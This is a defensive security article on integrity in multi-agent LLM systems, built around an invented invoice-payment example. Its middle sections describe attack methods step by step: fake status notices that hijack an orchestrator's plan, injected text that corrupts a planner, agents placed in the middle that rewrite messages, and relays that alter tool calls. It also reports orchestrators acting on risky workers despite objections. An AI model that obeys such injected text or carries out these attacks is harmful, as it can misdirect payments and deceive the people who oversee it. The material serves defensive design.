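# Integrity of multi-agent orchestration: signed plans, tamper-evident artifacts and write permissions

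## How an orchestrator delegates work, and where its instructions can be changed

In multi-agent orchestration, one language model, the *orchestrator*, plans a task and hands parts of it to other models. These are called *workers* or, in some products, subagents. The orchestrator and workers are all *agents*, meaning language models with standing instructions and, usually, tools they can call, such as a database or a payment service. The system has *integrity* when nobody has changed its plan, messages, files or permissions without authorization. Integrity is hard to ensure because much of what agents send each other is prose that one model writes and another has to interpret.

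*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) defines the orchestrator-worker architecture as one in which a central agent breaks a task into subtasks and gives them to specialised workers by writing their prompts. In the related planner-executor design, the workers also send back feedback, and the planner revises the plan until it gets the result it needs. Other systems have no central agent, and peers vote or bid for tasks instead. But central control dominated in 2025. The most frequent designs in one framework platform's published case studies were orchestrator-worker and a simpler one in which a router picks the worker whose job fits the request.

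### One request, from the mailbox to the bank

In an invented example, a bookkeeper types, "pay the invoices in this mailbox that match a purchase order, to registered vendors only, at most 5,000 in total". The system has three workers. An invoice reader opens the mailbox, which anyone can write to. A ledger worker reads the firm's purchase orders and its register of vendors. A payment worker can send money. The mailbox holds three invoices. Two of them, for 1,800 and 2,400, come from registered vendors and match purchase orders. The third, for 1,900, comes from an unregistered company. The system should make two payments, totaling 4,200.

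None of the models can access a bank account directly. Weber stresses that a language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes out a call with parameters, and the surrounding system executes the call and holds the credentials. This system, the *harness*, is ordinary program code that passes messages, runs tools and stores keys. It also assembles each model's *context*, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. OpenAI's hosted Agents API, for instance, automatically compacts a long context so that the work can continue.

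The orchestrator starts by writing a *task plan*. *Kaer* (2026), a design for securing such systems, defines a plan as an ordered sequence of subtasks, Π = (S₁, …, S_N), with exactly one agent for each. For the invoices, S₁ has the invoice reader extract the vendor, amount and order number from each email, S₂ has the ledger worker compare these details with the purchase orders and the register, and S₃ has the payment worker pay the invoices that remain after this check. The plan must also state that only registered vendors can be paid and that the payment limit is 5,000. The orchestrator may store the plan immediately. The lead agent in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) saves its plan to memory before it does anything else, so that the plan isn't lost when the system truncates a context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

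Agents give each other tasks and results in messages called *handoffs*. Anthropic's developers found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When early versions of the lead agent sent a single short line about the semiconductor shortage, workers misread the task or repeated one another's searches. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" only when control of the conversation moves to a specialist. It contrasts this with "agents as tools", where a manager stays in control and calls specialists as helpers, as the invoice orchestrator does. In hierarchies built this way, each worker treats the agent that called it as its user, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). The payment worker will therefore take orders from the orchestrator much as it would from the bookkeeper.

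The workers then call their tools and report back. In the orchestrator pattern described in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), each worker has its own context and returns only distilled findings. The orchestrator therefore sees only the invoice reader's summary of the emails, and the payment worker sees neither the emails nor the purchase orders. Only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system, which *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) treats as part of the design. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides what the agents exchange into data, such as the list of invoices, and metadata, such as progress updates and error messages. The orchestrator uses the metadata to choose which agent to call next, so a false status report can change how it delegates work.

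Finally, the orchestrator merges the reports into a payment list (some systems have a separate merger agent for this) and passes it to the payment worker. The worker writes a tool call and the harness executes it, sending the money. Every step before that produces only text, which someone could still correct.

### What can change on the way

A wrong payment can happen without an attacker. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates *loss* from *tampering*. Loss occurs, for example, when the orchestrator summarises the request and leaves out "registered vendors only", or when compaction drops the 5,000 limit. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear this way after several handoffs. Tampering means that someone changes a requirement on purpose. The final payment can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Explicit, checkable requirements help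 against loss, while tampering calls for some protection of the text itself. Structure alone leaves a system open to a well-formed forgery, and signatures alone may protect a list of requirements that was already incomplete when the harness signed it.

| What can change | In the invoice system | A harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Task plan | The three subtasks and their limits | The ledger check disappears, or 5,000 becomes 50,000 |
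| Message in transit | The payment list on its way to the payment worker | A different bank account replaces a vendor's own |
| Worker report | The ledger worker's list of matches | The 1,900 invoice appears as matched |
| Stored artifact | The payment list, saved as a file for approval | Someone edits the file after the approval and before the payment |
| Shared memory | Notes that all the agents can read on later runs | A false note records the unknown company as a verified vendor |
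| Permissions | The rules on which agent may use which tool | The invoice reader gains the payment tool |

An *artifact* is anything an agent produces that others rely on, such as a file, a report, a test result or a log entry. The main difference between shared memory and a single file is that an error in shared memory spreads further. Anthropic describes a shared-state pattern in which all agents read from and write to one persistent store, without a coordinator. Findings reach every agent at once, and so would the false note about the vendor. The note would still be there next week when a new invoice arrives from the same company.

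Permissions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the infrastructure. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) models each agent as having a role, a set of permitted tools and a boundary that determines which other agents may send it messages. *Kaer* restricts where each agent may send its output, using a policy that lists the permitted downstream agents. Such rules are stored in a registry or configuration file, and anyone who can edit it can remove all of its restrictions without changing any messages.

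### Who is in a position to change it

Dividing work among agents adds communication and trust relationships, and according to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), these may become attack surfaces. How much an attacker can do depends on their position in the system.

The easiest position for an attacker to gain is that of an author of outside content, which in the invoice system takes one email. Triedman and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who cannot prompt the system but can write something it will read. They also assume that the agents are benign.

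An intermediary on the message path can read and rewrite handoffs. It might be a proxy, a message queue, or a relay that shortens messages to save space. Mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity, prevents outsiders from reading or altering messages in transit. But the encryption ends at each hop, so an intermediary that is a legitimate endpoint still handles the messages in plain text.

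A compromised worker is an agent whose output an attacker controls, wholly or in part. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes an attacker who can manipulate one worker's context, or the label identifying its model, while the permissions, tools and harness stay unchanged. Every action in the workspace then still needs the orchestrator's authority, so the attacker can cause harm only by influencing the orchestrator's decision. A compromised ledger worker fits this case because it can report false matches but cannot pay anyone. A compromised payment worker is far more dangerous because it already holds the payment tool, and only a limit in the harness can stop it from taking money from the account.

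Someone who can write to a shared store can mislead an agent without contacting it, by leaving a false record for it to read. They might be another user of the same memory, an employee with access to the shared folder, or a worker from an unrelated task.

An attacker is in the strongest position when they control the orchestrator or the harness, and the harness gives them more power. A compromised orchestrator can write a malicious plan, but the harness can still block a payment above a fixed ceiling. A compromised harness can remove that ceiling and sign anything the attacker wants with the keys it holds. Chen and colleagues exclude both cases, and the theft of private keys, from their threat model.

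An attacker can use one of these positions to reach another. An outsider whose email takes over the invoice reader now controls a worker, and if the invoice reader can write to shared memory, the outsider can too.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

When an email compromises a worker, it usually does so through *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the injection direct when the user supplies the text and indirect when an attacker has planted it in outside content, such as a web page or an email. It works because developers join instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then rely on the output as if a firm boundary separated the two. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that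 no such boundary exists inside current models. A database can receive a customer's name in a slot that it will never execute as a command, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a model can do once an injection succeeds, using safeguards that do not themselves depend on a model.

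In computer security, this problem has an older name, the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Each part had followed its rules, and Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to state which one it was using. His remedy was the *capability*, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to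 write to it. To send output to the billing file, the user would have needed a token for that file, which the user did not have.

The payment worker is a deputy of the same kind. Its authority over the bank account comes from the firm, but some of the content of its orders comes from strangers' emails, through two other agents. Triedman and colleagues describe how workers can launder an attacker's request so that it arrives as the trusted output of a trusted agent. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The invoice reader meets this rule because it reads strangers' mail and cannot pay. But its report goes to agents with more power, so the rule protects only the first step unless the restriction stays with the text.

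### Hashes, signatures and the fixed form they need

A *hash function* condenses data of any length into a short value, the digest. Changing one figure in the payment list changes the digest, and if the function is sound, nobody can construct a second list with the same digest. A digest alone is enough to detect a change only if the original digest is stored where an attacker cannot alter it. Otherwise, the attacker can replace both the list and its digest without being detected.

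A *digital signature* ties the digest to a key. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. The signer computes the digest of the data and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The receiver computes the digest again and checks the signature with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the receiver that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret, which is why Chen and colleagues have the harness sign on the orchestrator's behalf and never let a key appear in a prompt. HMAC, which takes less computation, uses one shared secret both to make a tag and to check it. It detects changes equally well, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, so it cannot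 show which of several key-holders produced a message.

A signature covers exact bytes, but the same data can be written as different bytes. In JSON, a text format programs commonly use to exchange structured data, a limit of 5,000 can appear as 5000 or 5000.00, with or without spaces, before or after the field that names the vendor. Each variant has a different digest, so harmless reformatting would break the signature. *Canonicalization* prevents this by converting the data to one standard form before signing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) removes white space between elements, writes each number in one way (4.50 becomes 4.5), sorts the named fields and encodes the result as UTF-8. It keeps lists in their original order, which preserves the sequence of steps in a plan, such as checking before paying.

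These checks compare the exact wording, not the meaning, so "Registered vendors only" and "pay only registered vendors" have different digests. If a relay paraphrases a signed plan while trying to convey it faithfully, the check fails and the work stops. Chen and colleagues count this as a drawback of signing, though it does expose a loss that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### What has to be trustworthy

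Whichever component does the checking must work correctly. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the *trusted computing base* as the small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as opposed to the much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. Signatures help keep this base small. A receiver can fetch a signed message from an untrusted disk over an untrusted network and be just as sure who signed it, so neither the disk nor the network belongs to the base. An untrusted component may still cause a refusal. In the invoice system, a broken message queue could delay a legitimate payment, but it should never be able to cause a false one.

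Chen and colleagues put the harness inside the trusted computing base and all the models outside it. This division is natural for the invoice system too, but a designer can break it without noticing. If the 5,000 limit exists only as a sentence in the orchestrator's prompt, it holds only when the orchestrator applies it correctly, so the model has become part of the trusted base even if the diagram shows it outside. If the harness adds up the payments and refuses any that would exceed the limit, the limit holds even when the model is wrong.

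### Four questions about every message

Suppose the payment worker receives an order to pay 1,900 to the unregistered company. Four things are worth asking about it:

- Who sent this?
- Was it changed?
- Was the sender allowed to ask for it?
- Is it what the user wanted?

Lampson and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who sent a message, from authorization, which establishes what the sender may do. A request can pass through several machines that deserve different degrees of trust, so their theory can name the sender as one party *through* another. If A reports that B made a statement, the theory does not conclude that B made it, since A could be mistaken or lying. Similarly, the ledger worker's signature on "this invoice matches a purchase order" proves only that the ledger worker reported a match, and the purchase orders themselves may not show one.

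Each control addresses only some of the four questions. A digest stored in a safe place makes changes detectable. A signature does this too and also identifies the key that signed, even after the message has passed through queues and logs. Permissions and lists of allowed tasks determine what a sender may ask for, once something else has established who the sender is. The order for 1,900 could pass all of these checks despite being based on a false report from the ledger worker, because the orchestrator sent it, nobody altered it, and the orchestrator may order payments of that size.

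Checking whether the payment is what the user wanted means comparing it with the bookkeeper's original instruction, and some parts of that instruction are easier to check than others. "At most 5,000 in total" takes arithmetic, and "registered vendors only" takes a lookup, provided the register is reliable. "Match a purchase order" is less precise, because if the invoice is for 1,800 and the order was for 1,750, only the bookkeeper can tell whether they match.

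## Attacks on planning and on workers' reports

An attacker who wants the 1,900 paid does not have to forge a message or steal a key, because hostile text can reach the orchestrator inside authentic messages. The text can be in the workers' reports, which the orchestrator reads, or in documents and tool results, which it may read before it writes the plan.

### How a report turns into an order

Triedman and colleagues call the first kind of attack *control-flow hijacking*, because a false error message or status update changes which agents the system calls and in what order. In the invoice system it would go like this:

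1. The attacker sends an email that contains an imitation of a technical notice. According to the notice, the invoice cannot be processed until another agent completes some extra step.
2. The invoice reader doesn't obey the notice. It reports, accurately, what the email contained.
3. The orchestrator takes the notice as a fact about the state of the task. It cannot tell whether the mail tool produced the error or a stranger typed it.
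4. To get past the apparent error, the orchestrator adds the extra step to its plan and assigns it to a worker that has the right tool.
5. That worker receives an ordinary order from its own orchestrator and carries it out.

Triedman and colleagues tried to make three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) run an attacker's code as an extra step, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Hijacking succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, while three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in 0% to 1%. The range is approximate because the reported averages are not plain means of the results they summarize, but the gap is far too wide for this to change the comparison.

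The gap probably exists because an ordinary injection works only if the agent that reads the hostile text follows a stranger's instruction, which developers have trained models not to do. A hijack works if the agent merely passes the text on. This would explain why hijacks succeeded even on systems whose agents individually resisted direct and indirect injection, and even when agents refused to perform harmful actions. Some workers also gave warnings, but these were lost before they could affect what the orchestrator did next.

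All four models are from 2024 and long outdated, but the weakness has since reappeared in other frameworks and with newer models. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a set of demonstrations by the security company Trail of Bits, reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit, where the web-browsing worker could transfer the task directly to the code-running worker. One demonstration added a model to screen web content for attacks, but the hostile text came in through the web address, which the screening model never examined.

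*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in a smart home. A third-party search agent has no access to the door lock, but it shares a channel with an agent that does, and asks that agent to unlock the front door. An attacker can get the same result with an honest search agent by planting the request in the search results. Neither publication gives success rates, so they show that more frameworks have the flaw but not how often attacks succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues hijacked a system of GPT-5.2 agents in October 2026. Across their wider benchmark, attacks on undefended systems succeeded 12.9% of the time.

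The last step, getting a worker to obey, seems to be the easy part. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) isolated this step by having one agent ask another to run a malicious command. Every model tested ran it without an injection or a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training).

A worker agent that receives an unauthorized order usually has little way to detect it, since the order doesn't include what the user allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a confused-deputy case in which a user authorizes an orchestrator only to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only.

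### When another worker objects

If the invoice system had a second ledger worker that reported the company was not on the register, this should stop the payment, but it might not.

*MAStrike* (2026) describes an attack on a system that handles access to customers' accounts. The attacker changed the prompts of two workers so that one accepted invented evidence of identity and the other marked an unfamiliar session as trusted. A third worker, which the attacker had not altered, flagged the account-recovery activity as risky. The system reset the password anyway, and the orchestrator recorded a decision to proceed. This is a single case, picked because the attack worked.

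*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* measures how often an orchestrator relies on a worker with a risky goal. Each of its 1,890 tasks has one such worker and three that stay loyal to the user. The tests covered 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, including recent models such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. When another worker contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still took the risky worker's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases on average. The best combination did so in 48.0% of cases and the worst in all of them. When the orchestrator had to consult all four workers, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

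The 72.0% covers only runs in which a contradiction came up, so it is not a rate of harm. The risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs, and the systems that most often overrode a contradiction also tended to end with the least damage. Still, the result weakens the case for fixing the problem by adding workers. Swapping the labels that showed which workers belonged to the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Hiding such labels was the most consistent of three defenses. Checking before acting helped only when the harness returned enough evidence to check. In the invoice system, it would be safer for the harness to hold any payment on which the two ledger workers disagree, so that the orchestrator never weighs their reports against each other.

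### Injection before the plan exists

In the invoice system, the orchestrator writes its plan from the bookkeeper's request alone, before any emails are read. Many planners first read other material, such as a company procedure, search results, or notes saved from an earlier run. An attacker who can write to any of these can influence the plan before it is written.

Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, tested this on systems with three agents: a planner, an executor that carries out the steps, and a critic that judges whether the plan and the results still serve the user's goal. All three ran on the same model. The planner turns a goal g, a context x and a role r into a plan, π = P(g, x, r). The attacker can't touch the user's goal directly and can only add text to the context. That text looks like a retrieved document or a tool's output, and it attacks one of four things:

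| Attack | What it corrupts | What it could do to the invoice plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | The objective | "Pay matching invoices" becomes "clear every open invoice" |
| Priority inversion | The order of the steps | A payment becomes a compulsory first step, ahead of the ledger check |
| Context pollution | The facts the planner relies on | The unregistered company appears as an approved vendor |
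| Role confusion | The planner's idea of its job | The planner acts as a debt-settlement service |

The experiment tested nine models on four tasks (a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan) in 3,479 runs with simulated tools. A filter for known attack phrases caught none of the injections, because they contained no such phrases.

Wang argues that planning is a particularly good target because one injection can change every later task. An attack on a single tool call changes at most 1/n of an n-step plan, whereas an attack on the planner can change all of it. The average change reached the maximum of 1.00 in two of the 144 combinations of model, task and attack, which supports this possibility, but for most models it was between a half and three quarters.

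The comparison with tool calls is less convincing. It assumes that a corrupted tool result stays within its own step, but the hijacking attack works because an orchestrator revises later steps in response to a report. The definition of the effect also doesn't quite match its measurement. The definition compares the two plans position by position, while the measurement uses edit distance, the number of steps one must add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other, divided by the length of the longer plan. If an attacker inserts one step at the start of a three-step plan, every position changes, so the first formula gives 1.00 while the second gives 0.25.

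Other studies also suggest that the planner is a valuable target. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planner-executor systems, corrupting the planner did more damage than corrupting an executor, apparently because the planner's errors carried over into the subtasks it assigned.

*FlowSteer* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reaches the planner through the user's prompt, without any retrieved text. In tests with GPT-4o mini, a plainly worded false claim pushed the final answer to the attacker's target 29.6% of the time. Fitting the claim to an influential subtask and giving it an authoritative tone raised that rate to 57.4%. The altered prompt also changed the planner's workflow, which scored only about 0.6 for similarity to the clean version. Inspecting the finished workflow gave limited protection, but screening the prompt before planning reduced the attacker's success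 by up to 34%.

### What counts as success

The headline "attack success" figures in Wang measure the share of plans that the system's own critic marks as drifted or unsafe, not whether the attacker got what they wanted. Wang calls the share marked as aligned "stealth", and for attacked plans the two shares always add up to one. A low success score could therefore mean that the planner ignored the injection, or that the injection worked and the critic missed it.

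The success measure contradicts the attacker's stated aim, which is to move the plan as far as possible from the goal while the critic still reports that all is well. With the critic in place, every "success" is an attack that the critic caught. When Wang removes the critic, the success rate becomes 100%, on the grounds that nothing stops the plan. The score therefore counts flagged plans in one condition and unflagged plans in the other, so the drop from 100% when the critic returns does not show how much the critic helps.

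The way attack success was measured undermines the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. The claim rests on GPT-5 having the highest success rate, 68%, which is the share of plans made by GPT-5 under attack that GPT-5 also flagged as the critic. The rate may be high because the planner followed the attacks more often, or because the critic flagged plans more readily. The critic also flagged 52% of the travel plans that nobody had attacked. On the financial task, it flagged 17% of clean plans and 15% of those made from planted false facts.

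The other main measure is how much the plan changed, which doesn't depend on the critic. But a model asked twice for a plan will often give two different ones, so a change means little without knowing how much plans vary when there is no attack. Wang recorded this variation but reports it only in an appendix and does not subtract it from the main results. The table shows the change with and without an attack for four of the models, as simple averages over the four tasks.

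| Model | Plan change, no attack | Plan change, under attack | Flagged by critic, no attack | Flagged by critic, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 18% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.54 | 2% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o and Llama, the attacks changed plans far more than ordinary variation does, and the models' critics detected almost none of the change. But much of the raw difference is noise, and in some cases nearly all of it is. For example, GPT-4o's medical plans differed by 0.40 with no attack and by 0.39 under role confusion.

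A changed plan may still serve the user's goal, so Wang had two other judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, rate how well 200 plans from GPT-4o and Llama matched that goal. Clean plans scored a perfect 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had passed scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. This is the study's best evidence that some attacks do real damage unnoticed, although the size of the drop suggests that the plans partly strayed from the user's goal rather than being taken over by the attacker.

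The DeepSeek-R1 result is weak evidence that reasoning protects a planner until someone rules out a failure to read the plans. The test recorded no change in the model's plans under attack, which Wang credits to its explicit reasoning. But it also recorded no change without an attack on any of the four tasks, which is odd for a model that can word the same plan in many ways. The planner may really have been that stable, but the same zeros would appear if the program had failed to read the plans and was comparing one empty list with another.

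### Comparing the plan with another model's

Wang proposes two defenses. The first, GoalAnchorCheck, has the same model rate how closely each step of the plan relates to the user's original goal, and flags the plan if the average rating is below 0.4. The second, CrossAgentConsensus, has a model from a different family write its own plan for the same goal without seeing the injected text, and flags the original plan if the edit distance between the two exceeds 0.4.

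Both did well on GPT-5, where the goal check flagged 84% to 95% of attacked plans, depending on the attack, and the comparison flagged 89% to 97%. On GPT-4o, the goal check flagged 12% to 75% and the comparison 43% to 89%. The gap was widest on Llama, where the goal check flagged at most 23% and the comparison at least 80%. Context pollution was generally the hardest attack for the goal check to detect, probably because a plan built on false facts can still be about the right goal.

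The study reports no false-alarm rate, which matters because users would soon turn off a check that often stopped legitimate work. A defense that flags every plan detects 100% of attacks, and the comparison seems to flag too many. It flagged all of DeepSeek-R1's attacked plans, although according to the study no attack had changed them. If that is right, these detections are all false alarms, caused by two models planning the same task differently. The threshold also looks too tight. Even without an attack, o1's plans for the financial report differed from one another by 0.54 on average, and a plan from another model family would presumably differ by more.

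Wang also states that the two new checks together beat three older defenses in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the printed results show 11 wins, two ties and three losses. Four of the wins are on DeepSeek-R1.

### Why a second agent on the same model may be a weak check

Wang concludes from these results that a critic running on the same model as the planner shares the planner's blind spots, and that security requires using different models. This is plausible, because if a sentence in a retrieved document leads a model to treat a payment as legitimate, a second copy of that model may well approve the resulting plan.

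The study gives mixed evidence for this theory. GPT-4o fits it, catching between 0% and 10% of attacks when asked to critique its own plans. Llama's results don't fit as reported in detail, where its self-critique caught between 30% and 100% of attacks depending on the type, although the text says it caught none. Llama was also one of the two outside judges, which agreed closely that the attacked plans, including Llama's own, had got worse, so it could detect the problem when asked in a different way. GPT-5 doesn't fit the theory either, since it checked its own work throughout and its critic flagged most attacked plans.

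The comparison defense has a further confound. The second planner is a different model from the first, and it also hasn't read the hostile text. Wang didn't test a fresh copy of the first model that hadn't read the text, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the different model and how much from the clean context.

Research on ordinary errors, with no attacker involved, gives firmer support. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another family. Stronger models were also more likely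 to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model. Part of the reason may be that newer reasoning models already check their work as they go, so a second check by the same model finds less.

How much different models' errors overlap depends on the measure used. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B gets wrong in the same way every time. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That work used mostly multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers, so some of the agreement is chance.

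A different model is not always a better checker than the model that did the work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether models can find errors in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting errors in its own solutions, as the theory predicts. But Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three checkers compared, marked nearly everything as correct regardless of which model had written it, so a checker that weak would have approved the bad payment too.

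*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of review by the same model and by a different one. It used 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model, which saw the finished work but not the conversation behind it, did about as well as GPT-5.4, and the difference was not significant. The two models found partly different errors. One review from each caught 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from its being a different model. The records include no raw output from the same-model sessions, and Song discarded one run because its findings might not have been genuine.

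There is a reasonable case for using a different model to catch honest mistakes, but only a weak one for using it to catch attacks. For the invoice system, a sensible choice of reviewer is a capable model from another developer that receives the bookkeeper's original request and the plan, but none of the material the planner read. Withholding that material is probably at least as important as changing the model, since the same four kinds of injected text shifted the plans of eight of the nine models Wang tested. Such a reviewer could notice that the ledger check was missing from the plan, but not that the ledger worker had reported a match that doesn't exist, because the plan itself would look correct.

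## Authenticating components and protecting their messages

In the attacks described so far, every message arrived as its sender wrote it. An attacker who sits between two agents can change the message, for example by replacing a vendor's bank account in the payment list. The money then goes to the wrong account even if both agents do their jobs correctly.

### An attacker between two agents

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests what an attacker can achieve by tampering only with the messages sent to a single agent. In this attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle, the attacker runs a separate language model that reads each message bound for the victim, evaluates how well its own last instruction worked, and writes a new one suited to the victim's role. The attacker cannot change any agent's prompt or tools, or the messages between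 the other agents.

The attacker's goal was either to change the output in a specific way or to make the system refuse to work. The changes included moving a multiple-choice answer four letters along and giving a program an extra function that scans the user's directories. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in all 64 combinations of goal, task, framework and communication structure. Programs were easier to corrupt than answers (73% to 99%), probably because an extra function doesn't stop a program from working.

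The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's position. When three agents in the AutoGen framework discussed biology questions, the attacker changed the answer 43.9% of the time through the second speaker and 95.3% of the time through the third. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, attacks through the chief executive and the chief product officer never worked, while attacks through the two roles that take part in coding worked 45% to 69% of the time.

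Rearranging the agents is not a dependable defense, because the same structure can be the safest in one framework and the most exposed in another. He et al. found that chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, were the most exposed. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt their attack with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. On multiple-choice questions, AutoGen's chain was the safest structure, with an attack success rate of 20.1%, against 58% to 84% for the others. In a second framework, CAMEL, the chain was the worst, at 89.8%.

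### Relays that rewrite a model's answers

He and colleagues assumed the attacker was already on the message path. Encryption would keep many outsiders off that path, but it doesn't protect against an intermediary the user has chosen. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied relays, services that forward an agent's requests to a model provider, often to save money or get around regional restrictions. Of 25 popular agent applications they checked, 23 let users supply their own credentials or choose a custom endpoint, though this doesn't show how many users have a relay. A relay has to decrypt messages to route them, so it can also change them. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 428 routers on public sale, which found nine that injected code into responses.

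A model's response contains prose, which the developer reads, and fields that the agent executes, such as a tool call. The relay rewrites one of these fields, then uses the user's account to have the same model reword the surrounding prose to match. The tampering happens after the model has answered, so the model's safety training cannot prevent it.

In one test, the coding agent Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. The relay replaced a call that neutralizes untrusted input with one that does not. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. Over a larger set of Django bugs, the tampered patches failed a hidden security check 69.0% of the time, against 10.5% for runs without tampering. They passed the public tests slightly less often than untampered patches (52% against roughly 60%), a gap too small to reveal the attack. The best detector that examined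 the code caught 9% of the tampered patches.

### Mutual TLS between the orchestrator and the payment worker

In TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, normally only the server proves its identity. For *mutual TLS*, each end needs a private key and a *certificate*, a document in which a certificate authority vouches, with its own signature, that the matching public key belongs to a named party. If the orchestrator opens the connection, the current version, TLS 1.3, works roughly like this:

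1. The orchestrator's harness sends a random value and a temporary public key.
2. The payment worker's harness replies with a temporary public key of its own. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other's public key and gets the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. They encrypt everything after this point.
3. The payment worker asks for the orchestrator's certificate, sends its own, and uses its long-term private key to sign a digest of the exchange so far.
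4. The orchestrator checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate is in date and names the payment worker, and that the signature is valid.
5. The orchestrator sends its own certificate and signature, and the payment worker makes the same checks.
6. Each side confirms, with a value computed from the shared secret, that both saw the same exchange. Every later piece of data carries a tag that exposes any change.

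The signatures cover the temporary keys, so an intermediary that substitutes its own keys fails the check. By the end of the exchange, each side has proved that it holds the private key for a name the authority vouched for. This confirms to the payment worker that it is connected to the orchestrator's harness, but doesn't show whether an email has misled the orchestrator's model or whether the orchestrator is allowed to order this payment.

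A certificate that lasts for years is an attractive target for theft, especially if its key is stored in a file. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, replaces it with a short-lived *workload identity*. A local service checks facts about the process, such as which machine and container it runs in, and issues a certificate that typically lasts about an hour and renews automatically. A stolen key soon becomes useless, although an attacker who still controls the process can keep getting new ones. Because the identity belongs to the process, the ledger worker and the payment worker cannot be told apart by their certificates if they run in the same process.

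### Where the encrypted connection ends

Suppose the firm puts a message queue between the orchestrator and the payment worker, so that orders survive a restart. Each side of the queue now has its own mutual TLS connection. The queue decrypts an order, stores it and encrypts it again for the second connection. Anyone who controls the queue can change the account number while the order is in plain text, and the payment worker will receive the altered order over a valid connection. A log has the same weakness if the payment worker reads its unfinished orders back from it.

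Stronger encryption on either connection would not help, so Chen and colleagues treat signatures on the messages themselves as a complement to mutual TLS.

### What to sign, and how to stop replays

Anything outside the signature can still change without detection. For a payment order, the orchestrator's harness should sign at least these fields:

| Signed field | Attack it exposes |
|---|---|
| Action, account and amount | The queue substitutes another account |
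| Sender | Someone passes off another agent's order as the orchestrator's |
| Named recipient | An order meant for a test system reaches the live payment worker |
| Task identifier | A genuine order turns up in a different job |
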